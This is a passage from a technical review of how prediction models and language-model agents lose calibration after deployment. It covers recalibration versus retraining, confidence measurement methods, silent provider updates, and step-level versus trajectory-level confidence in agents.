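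The benefit of retraining may also be specific to this starting model, which had only early loans to learn from. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* also used LendingClub loans, but started with a model trained on about 135,000 loans from 2013. A new model trained on 2016 loans beat it by only 0.008 to 0.016 in AUC on the same test loans. Recalibrating the 2013 model by shifting its intercept had already removed most of the calibration error. Other teams can run this comparison before committing to retraining. If a trial model trained on recent data ranks held-out cases hardly better than the current one, recalibration is probably enough.

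Retraining on a long window can also leave a model miscalibrated. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the base rate rises steadily over five years of training data, the model will be calibrated to the middle of that period. Refitting the intercept to the latest outcomes can correct this.

### Finding the cause first

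The LendingClub correction may have been unnecessary. The default rate rose from 15.6% for 2013 loans to 23.3% for 2016 loans, but the published data exclude loans that were still running, which can make recent loans look riskier than they were. If that explains the rise, the new intercept would overstate the risk of every future applicant. The study's data can't be used to check this because they don't record each loan's length.

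Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating a model without first asking why it is miscalibrated. In their main example, Hospital B tests a cancer recurrence model from Hospital A and finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals evaluate tissue samples differently. Recalibration makes the model fit Hospital B's data. But if Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model will soon be the right one. If Hospital B's method is unusual, other hospitals should prefer the original.

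They recommend finding the cause before choosing a repair. One study they cite found that family history predicted prostate cancer more strongly in some places than in others. Research studies recorded almost any affected relative, while ordinary clinics noted only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young close relative. A hospital that knows this can choose the right version of a model based on how its staff record family history, without collecting new outcome data.

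Their examples concern models that move between hospitals, but the argument also applies to a broken data feed. In the earlier case, half of the lender's borrowers have missing inputs and the system scores them 0.1. Borrowers with that score now default at 15.6% overall, so recalibration changes 0.1 to 0.156 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. The calibration curve is perfect again, but the AUC is still 0.625, and borrowers with missing data default at 20%. When someone fixes the feed, the recalibrated model overestimates the low group's risk, which is 10%. Fixing the feed at the start would have restored both calibration and the AUC.

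Recalibration can also undo a model's benefits. If the model seems to overestimate risk only because doctors acted on its predictions, lowering those predictions would make doctors less likely to give the treatment that worked. Jenkins and colleagues add that constant updates may not suit a model used to compare hospitals, because the comparison needs a fixed standard.

This advice is difficult to follow mainly because investigations take time and expertise, and the data may not reveal a cause. Swaminathan and colleagues accept this, but argue that even a partial explanation leads to better adjustments. If wrong probabilities are already causing bad decisions, a temporary intercept correction seems reasonable while the investigation continues. The team should keep monitoring the original scores, because the correction removes the symptom that led to the alarm.

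### Checking the repair before release

An update that looks better on the team's own data may not be better on new cases. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested the common rule of accepting any update that improves the validation score. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates did no better than the old model on data set aside for the final check. This happens because teams often use the same data to choose the best of many candidates and to measure its improvement, which favours candidates that scored well by chance. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when the gain was above two points.

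A stricter rule reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. It requires choosing the update on one part of the data, testing it on another, and accepting it only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a set margin. An intercept update is less prone to false improvements because it involves no choice among candidates.

Even a better model can make new mistakes on cases that the old one ranked correctly. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates that added a data source available for only some emergency patients. The update that improved prediction pushed patients without the new data down the alert list. Recalibration avoids this problem because it preserves the ranking.

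Recalibration can change who gets flagged at a fixed threshold. In the ten-year surgery study by Davis and colleagues, recalibrating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration but lowered its sensitivity below the initial level. A team that recalibrates a model should therefore review its thresholds too.

### Whether an update helps every group

Davis and colleagues also checked whether updates chosen for the whole population helped women and men equally, and Black and White patients equally. The results depended on the model and the metric.

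Without updates, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Recalibration returned this difference to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and had no effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups, but a difference remained.

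Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed, but only because the model got worse for men. Updates improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap ended up larger than it would have been without them. A team should therefore look at each group's results as well as the difference between groups.

The updates in this study applied the same correction to everyone with a given score, so the largest group influenced them most. Suppose 10% of the lender's borrowers are women and defaults halve only among men. A new intercept for the whole population would lower a score of 0.6 to about 0.43. That is close to the 40% default rate among men who had scored 0.6, but 60% of the women with that original score still default. The update improves calibration overall but makes it worse for women, whose predictions were correct before.

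Separate intercepts would fix this, but they need enough outcomes from each group. In the surgery data, women had 9% of the operations and about 2% of all patients got pneumonia, so observing 100 cases among women would take at least 55,000 operations. Separate intercepts for racial groups also raise an ethical objection because, as Swaminathan and colleagues point out, they are equivalent to adding race as a predictor, which researchers usually discourage without a strong causal reason.

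## Confidence in language models and how it shifts after deployment

The models discussed so far each gave a probability for one defined event, such as a loan default. A language model that answers customers' questions usually gives no probability, and the questions have little in common. To measure its calibration, a team needs an event that applies to every answer, usually that the answer is correct. Confidence is then the estimated probability that an answer is correct, and the base rate is the model's accuracy.

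The running example still works if we replace "default" with "wrong answer". Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. It gets 720 right of the 800 it answers with 90% confidence, and 80 right of the 200 it answers with 40% confidence. Its accuracy is 80%, its calibration is perfect and its AUC is 0.75. The table shows three ways accuracy could fall to 70%.

| | At launch | Confidence and separation unchanged | Facts go out of date | Questions get harder and confidence adjusts |
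|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Correct when 90% confident | 90% | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| Correct when 40% confident | 40% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.155 | 0.190 | 0.150 |

In the second column, the model assigns 90% confidence to 95% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, up from 90% and 40% at launch. The difference is still 50 percentage points, so confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before, but it is now too high.

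In the last column, 400 answers instead of 200 have 40% confidence. Users get 100 more wrong answers, but the calibration chart is still perfect and the AUC has risen. A team that tracked only those two metrics would miss the degradation. Mean confidence would reveal it, and the team could calculate that without grading any answers.

Measuring accuracy requires grading, and graders make mistakes. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge with a human on 200 answers to questions about news events. The human accepted 58.5% of the answers and the AI judge 53%. With that judge, a perfectly calibrated model would seem overconfident by more than five percentage points, and replacing the judge could be mistaken for drift in the model.

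### When confidence falls along with accuracy

A model's confidence can only fall if something about the question or the model's attempt to answer it indicates difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely confidence follows difficulty. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. In one set, LifeEval, each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

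When the margin narrowed from 20 years to one year, the models' guesses went from a 92% chance of being right to a 9.6% chance. Their average confidence fell a little over half as much, from 80.5% to 34.2%.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted their confidence better than the six chat models. For each 10-point fall in the best achievable accuracy, overconfidence rose by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 points in the chat models. If deployed models behaved the same way, a calibration chart would show most of the accuracy lost on harder questions for a chat model, but little of it for a reasoning model.

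Confidence also varies with the type of error. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), it was lowest for reasoning failures and highest for hallucinated answers, which state invented facts. Confidence in hallucinated answers averaged 0.84 before the model worked on the question and 0.76 afterwards. An increase in invented facts would therefore be unlikely to lower mean confidence.

### Where confidence comes from

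A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, a team can read the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" directly. This doesn't work well for free text, because the probability of a correct answer can be split among many wordings. It also fails if the model has already written out its reasoning and reached an answer. As Michael and colleagues point out, once the text contains "the answer should be C", the probability of "C" mostly reflects that sentence. They also couldn't get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek or for OpenAI's o3 model.

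A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether a given answer to a question is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence. This works for free text, but it still requires access to token probabilities.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage. This works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. Chat models tested on LifeEval gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a stated percentage may reflect a learned way of speaking instead of the model's uncertainty.

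Teams can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. A model that repeats the same mistake every time will also appear confident. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that the service it used for Sonnet 5 did not let users set the temperature, so the samples were not strictly comparable with those from other models.

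Studies disagree about which method of measuring confidence is best. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models where they could compare the two. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that stated percentages were much worse than P(True) in all six chat models tested. That study asked the models about every answer option in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the models gave many of those high percentages. A team should use one method throughout, because switching methods can change the measured calibration even if the answers stay the same.

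### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the original and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
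| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the calibration loss came from post-training, and the chat format added a little more. One cited explanation is that reward models used in post-training tend to favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

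They also found that models are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Moving an answer from the user's message to the model's own turn raised confidence by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal ratings such as "high". Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

The experiment covers open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, because it needs both versions of each model and companies seldom release the original version of their largest models. The results still show why a team shouldn't assume that a more accurate new version is also better calibrated.

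### Probabilities of the wrong event

KalshiBench tests whether models can forecast real events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled after the models' training data ended. Five leading models of late 2025 had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability that the outcome would be "yes".

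| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier skill | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" under 50% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 191 | 177 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 0.28 | −0.41 | 204 | 42 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 0.30 | −0.44 | 228 | 117 | 82% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 0.30 | −0.45 | 211 | 70 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 0.40 | −0.80 | 231 | 1 | 80% |

Accuracy varied by only five points across the five models, but expected calibration error (ECE) varied by a factor of three. Only Claude had positive Brier skill, which means the other four scored worse than a constant forecast of the 40% base rate. Nel concludes that all five are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

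The counts of "no" answers suggest another explanation for much of the difference. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it was probably reporting its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". A confident "no" would then count as a confident "yes". Three other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude's two counts nearly match.

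The last column mostly avoids this problem because it measures how far each probability is from 50% in either direction. By that measure, all five models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from about 4 points for Claude to 16 for Qwen. When GPT-5.2 gave a probability above 90%, its answer was wrong 28% of the time, which is clearly overconfident but far better than you would expect from its ECE.

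The same confusion could cause a false alarm in live monitoring. If an update switched which of the two probabilities a model reports, the ECE could suddenly triple even though the model's answers stayed the same. Comparing each answer with its stated probability, as in the table, would reveal the switch without waiting for outcomes.

### Facts that go out of date

A deployed model's training data stop at a cutoff date, but facts keep changing, so the same question can later have a different correct answer. This is called concept drift. To study it, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested six small open models on 1,342 changeable facts, such as who coaches a football club or owns a company. The models' cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

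Token entropy, which measures a model's confidence by how widely it spreads its next-token probabilities, was close to useless for telling changed facts from unchanged ones. Semantic entropy and two other detection methods were no more useful, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.83 to 0.95. The models therefore contain some information about which facts are likely to have changed, but their confidence barely reflects it. Using that information requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

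The third column of the first table shows that ageing facts worsen both calibration and discrimination. One in eight correct answers goes out of date, whatever its confidence, so mean confidence stays at 80% while accuracy falls to 70%. The outdated answers have the same spread of confidence scores as the correct ones, so the AUC also falls, from 0.75 to 0.67. With 1,000 graded answers, the calibration gap would be about nine standard errors and the fall in AUC about five, so the calibration alarm would still tend to go off first.

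Almeida and colleagues asked nine models more than 23,000 questions about events from 2015 to April 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022, then dropped for 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' training data ended. Most models also refused to answer more often. One likely reason is that a model has no old answer to repeat when an event is entirely new.

A team that leaves refusals out of its calibration chart would miss part of this decline. It should report the refusal rate next to the chart, since refusals also leave users without an answer.

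Newer training data can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on all the events, but by only 2 points on those before 2023.

### New topics, new options and a changed mix

New users can bring topics that the developers never tested. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied this for language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a support ticket, and give each option a probability. They used two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were news topics, sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and science questions. They then tested four kinds of shift:

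- **New domains:** bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 topics, and MMLU questions.
- **Class-prior shift:** news stories in which the most common topic was 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest.
- **Emerging classes:** requests of which half fit none of the listed intents, with "none of the above" as an option.
- **Changed option lists:** familiar questions with the options reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate.

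The table gives averages for each kind of shift, before and after a repair that combined fine-tuning with temperature scaling.

| Data | Accuracy, 0.6B | ECE, 0.6B | Accuracy, 4B | ECE, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 73% → 79% | 0.18 → 0.02 | 91% → 91% | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| New domains | 30% → 35% | 0.47 → 0.11 | 62% → 62% | 0.35 → 0.12 |
| Class-prior shift | 80% → 90% | 0.16 → 0.05 | 89% → 89% | 0.11 → 0.05 |
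| Emerging classes | 68% → 72% | 0.19 → 0.15 | 87% → 86% | 0.12 → 0.07 |
| Changed option lists | 67% → 75% | 0.23 → 0.07 | 91% → 90% | 0.09 → 0.06 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened far more in new domains than under the other changes. On the bank messages, the unrepaired small model was right 18% of the time, with an average calibration gap of 47 points. Changes to the option list mainly hurt the small model.

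The repair combined fine-tuning with temperature scaling. Across all the shifted data, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.289 to 0.087 in the small model and from 0.182 to 0.078 in the larger one. Fine-tuning alone brought the ECE to 0.126 in both models, and temperature scaling produced the remaining reduction. The fine-tuning included "anchors", which are penalties for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from the original model's. The repair used only familiar tasks, so a team could apply it before any shift occurs.

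Better calibration did not make the small model useful in new domains. After the repair, it still classified only 19% of the bank messages correctly. Its ECE on those messages fell to 0.11 because its confidence had dropped to nearly match its accuracy.

A model can be allowed to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Saeed and colleagues set confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. When confidence was measured by the highest option probability alone, the error rate exceeded this limit in 15 of 27 tests on the small model and 5 of 27 on the larger one. When the score also included the number of options and the margin between the top two, the error rate exceeded the limit in only 5 and 3 tests, but the models answered only 38% and 56% of the shifted questions, respectively. On the bank messages and tweets, no threshold could have helped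 much, because even the small model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

### Detecting a changed mix of answers

Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms that don't require outcome data. Each simulated stream had 200 familiar cases followed by 200 that included shifted ones. Two CUSUM alarms caught 97% to 100% of the switches to new domains or emerging classes, usually within 13 cases. One was based on how far the inputs were from familiar ones, and the other on a combined risk score.

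Detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representations of the inputs caught at most 1% of class-prior shifts, because each news story still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before. In the loan example, a changed base rate altered the histogram of scores because each score was the probability of one particular outcome. Here, confidence refers to whichever option the model picks, so it can stay the same when one option becomes more common.

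A test on the predicted labels worked much better. It compares how often the model picked each option in the latest 50 cases and in a reference period, using a chi-squared test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It caught 95% of class-prior shifts with the small model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. When only half of the new cases came from the shifted data, it caught 80% and 86%. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target.

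The shift the test detected did little harm in this experiment. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) stayed close to their averages on familiar tasks. The comparison is rough because those averages cover four tasks and the shifted data covers only one. An alarm from this test is therefore a reason to grade some recent answers to check whether performance has dropped.

In the last part of the study, the models were updated on data from each new domain. An update was accepted only if the new version did significantly better on 80 held-out cases and lost no more than five points on earlier tasks. This rule rejected every update in a control stage where nothing had changed. On the small model, final accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66% to 68% for five standard methods. On the larger model, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with those methods, because 80 cases were too few to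 confirm small but real gains.

### Changed prompts and retrieval

Operators often edit the prompt around a user's question or change how the system retrieves documents, and small edits can matter. Adding one near-duplicate option to familiar questions lowered the unrepaired 0.6B model's accuracy from 73% to 59% and raised its ECE from 0.18 to 0.28. In *Beyond Calibration*, translating questions into a less widely used language did less damage. GPT-5.4's calibration hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's got somewhat worse on factual recall.

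Losing retrieval could do much more harm. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in reports by the UN's climate panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% right with web search and 48.7% without it. The reports are public, so the search may have found the scientists' ratings. A support assistant that looks up answers in a company's documents depends on retrieval in much the same way.

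Giving a model longer to reason before answering made it overestimate the scientists' confidence more, and beyond a modest amount of reasoning, its accuracy improved little or not at all. This doesn't directly show how a larger reasoning budget affects a deployed model's calibration, which depends on the model's confidence in its own answers. But it is a reason to recheck calibration after changing the reasoning budget.

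### A new model behind the same name

Many companies use language models through a provider's interface and select a model by name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change the model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that compliance documents may then describe a different model from the one customers receive.

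*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 models and services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. At one provider, it detected nine changes across 14 services, or about two per service per year. Its method requests a single token and checks whether the token probabilities have changed, which costs about $0.14 a year per service. This can detect a change, but not whether the answers or the calibration got worse.

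To find that out, a team needs questions with known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed audit set, running it again whenever the provider, version or settings change, and comparing accuracy and calibration before and after. Because the questions stay the same, new users or topics can't cause a difference. For the assistant in the running example, the standard error of the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about one point with 1,000 audit questions and about 3.5 points with 100.

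A fixed test set won't contain the topics that new users bring, and outdated answers will count as correct unless someone keeps the answer key current.

### Whether calibration fails first over time

No published study appears to follow one deployed language model for months and measure both its calibration and its discrimination. The studies that retest models over time measure other things. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

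Most of the evidence in this section comes from comparing topics, prompts or models at roughly one point in time. Even the questions about events from different years were all asked in the same week. Such comparisons show what could happen to a deployed model, but not how quickly it would happen or which metric would change first.

The closest evidence on the order of failure comes from models that change during further training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five open models on one task after another and retested them on earlier tasks. They measured coverage, which is how often a set of likely answers includes the right one. For each task, they set a probability threshold at which the set would include the right answer 90% of the time, then kept it fixed as the model changed.

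In the most extreme case, coverage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across the classification tasks, coverage fell on average 3.4 times as much as accuracy, probably because coverage depends on the model's probabilities, which fine-tuning can change without changing the top answer.

Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, coverage on a task fell from 87% to 34% after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points. But accuracy started at 30% on a task with three possible answers, no better than guessing, so it had little room to fall. The study also compares coverage with accuracy rather than AUC, so it can't show that calibration fails before discrimination.

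The result fits two earlier studies of neural networks, though neither followed a deployed language model. According to Shihab and colleagues, in 2017 Guo and colleagues documented miscalibration without a loss of accuracy, and in 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened on shifted data even where accuracy partly held up.

Resetting the threshold for each task with 200 held-out examples cut the coverage loss from 33 points to 2 in the hardest sequence of tasks. Using one shared threshold for all tasks left a loss of nearly 6 points. A team that fine-tunes its own model can therefore keep a small labelled sample for each task and reset the thresholds after every update.

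To measure the order in which failures appear in live use, a team could combine a fixed audit set with new forecasting questions each month. Running the 300 questions in KalshiBench cost between $0.36 and $30 per model. With 300 answers at about 70% accuracy, the team could estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy to within about five percentage points, so it would need several months of data to detect a small drift.

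## Monitoring confidence in agents that work over many steps

A coding agent may take 50 steps to fix a bug and state its confidence many times along the way. But an agent's full sequence of steps on a task, called a trajectory, has only one outcome, which here is whether the bug is fixed. A monitor therefore needs a calibrated probability that the whole task will succeed.

If an agent takes 50 independent steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all 50 right in about 36% of trajectories (0.98⁵⁰). At 96% per step, it does so in only 13%. That two-point drop would be hard to see on a chart of per-step accuracy, but it would cut the agent's success rate by almost two thirds.

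Real steps are rarely independent, so assuming independence can underestimate or overestimate the share of trajectories without mistakes. If all of the agent's mistakes fall in the same 2% of tasks, which it gets wrong from start to finish, step accuracy is 98% and 98% of trajectories have no mistakes. If the same number of mistakes were spread so that every trajectory contained exactly one, step accuracy would still be 98%, but no trajectory would be free of mistakes.

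Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. A built-in planner calculates the distance to the goal, so they could label a step as wrong if it increased that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the step success rates gave a 14% chance of 50 steps without a mistake. The real figure was 27%, because mistakes clustered in the same trajectories.

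The calculation also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. If an agent repaired half of its mistakes, the 36% would rise to 61%. In ALFWorld, Qwen and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, returned to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of the trajectories that contained a mistake, but only 8% to 10% of those trajectories succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing mistakes, although the tasks on which agents make mistakes are probably also harder.

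### Turning step confidence into one number

Suppose the agent states 98% confidence at every step and is right 98% of the time. Its step-level ECE is zero. If a dashboard averages the step confidences and presents the result as the chance that the task succeeds, it shows 98% when only 36% of tasks succeed.

Multiplying the values would give the right answer in this case, but it magnifies small errors. If the agent states 98% and is right 96% of the time, the ECE for individual steps is only 0.02, but the product is 23 percentage points too high. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect in chains of only four questions, where an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

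*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares three other ways to combine the confidence of each step into a single number: the last step's confidence, the mean and the minimum. The choice can change the result greatly. In a trajectory with 48 steps at 98%, one at 60% and a last step at 95%, the last value is 95%, the mean is 97%, the minimum is 60% and the product is 22%.

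They tested a standard agent on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The minimum had the lowest ECE on both, at 0.255 and 0.329, compared with 0.306 and 0.335 for the last step. But the minimum can never be higher than the other two, so it will tend to look better for any overconfident agent. It also tends to fall as trajectories get longer, so it partly measures length. On WebShop, the last step had the best Brier score.

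*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last step's confidence score is also good for ranking. The study tested five open models on three sets of hard research questions and asked for a confidence score at every step. The final score had an average AUC of 0.85, and none of the other ways of combining the scores did better.

However, that signal is only available very late. Halfway through a trajectory, stated confidence had an AUC of about 0.60, and even 90% of the way through it was below 0.70. One reason is that agents often abandon a line of search, and their confidence in a search they later drop says little about the final answer. On one set of questions, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of trajectories, with an average of 8.5 changes per trajectory. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to restart the task, which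 worked better in their tests than intervening midway.

### A calibrator that uses the whole trajectory

A team with labelled trajectories can learn how to combine the signals. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens it wrote. The features fall into four families:

- how confidence changes from step to step
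- how much it varies within a step
- its level at the first and last steps
- the trajectory's structure, such as the number of steps

A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. It has so few parameters that a few hundred trajectories are enough to train it. The table compares it with the average token probability in the last step, before and after temperature scaling. Each entry gives the ECE, then the AUC.

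| Questions | Last step | Last step, temperature-scaled | 48-feature calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 0.686, 0.604 | 0.436, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The fairest comparison is with the temperature-scaled version, since it was also fitted to outcomes. In that comparison, the calibrator's main advantage on SimpleQA and GPQA is in ranking. Its huge gain in ECE on HLE is less impressive, because the published scores suggest that the agent solved only about one question in ten. A logistic regression can learn that base rate, but temperature scaling could not correct for it because it has no intercept. The calibrator's Brier score on HLE was 0.090, about what a constant forecast of 10% would get.

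The calibrator transferred well to some new tasks and badly to others.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the target | AUC | AUC if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

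The third row clearly shows calibration failing while discrimination holds. Zhang, Xiong and Wu attribute MMLU-Pro's poor transfer to its multiple-choice format, which leads to a different style of reasoning. But a much lower success rate would also produce an unchanged AUC with an ECE of 0.5. If that is the cause, fitting a new intercept to some HLE outcomes would remove much of the calibration error.

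For coding agents, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the same probability partly from the model's internal states.

### How calibration changes during a trajectory

To test an agent's confidence before a task ends, Lin and colleagues ask it at every step for the probability that the whole task will succeed. They compare each answer with the eventual outcome and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) across all steps. They then repeat the comparison for each stage, keeping the sign of the gap between predicted and actual success to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

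The step-number baseline serves as the comparison. It must not include the trajectory's total length, which is unknown until the trajectory ends and can give away the outcome. In one test, 77% of the trajectories that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

| Agent and task | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUC | Step number only: ECE | Step number only: AUC |
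|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

In the last row, the AUC is below 0.5, so higher confidence was associated with failure. Recalibration brought Llama's ECE below 0.001, but only by giving almost every checkpoint the same low probability, which left the AUC at 0.498. A team choosing by ECE alone would have picked this useless forecast over the other three tested on Llama.

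Calibration also changed during the trajectory, which the overall ECE did not show. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, Qwen was underconfident by 17 percentage points at the first step and overconfident by 32 at the sixth. In ALFWorld, the other Qwen model went from 12 points underconfident in the first ten steps to 42 points overconfident in the last ten. On HotpotQA, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident throughout, by a margin that grew from 25 points to 61, though the later figure is based on only 13 checkpoints.

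Part of this change arises because successful trajectories tend to finish early, so most of those still running near the limit will fail. An agent that stated 50% at every step would become overconfident in the same way. The error still matters because it occurs when someone may be deciding whether to let the agent continue. A single recalibration curve for all steps doesn't fix it. On HotpotQA, such a curve cut the overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged.

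Confidence in single steps can also drift in the opposite direction from confidence in the whole task. In the last ten steps of ALFWorld, Qwen underestimated the accuracy of its individual steps by 31 points while it overestimated its chance of finishing the task by 42 points.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve an agent's stated confidence through training. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each ALFWorld task several times. Training rewarded it for success and for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual outcome, as measured by variants of the Brier score. A control version received rewards only for success and for stating its confidence in the right format.

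| Version | ECE, all steps | AUC, first three steps | AUC between attempts at the same task, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.419 | 0.689 | 0.606 |
| Control | 0.429 | 0.708 | 0.571 |
| Four versions trained on confidence | 0.053–0.115 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.585–0.661 |

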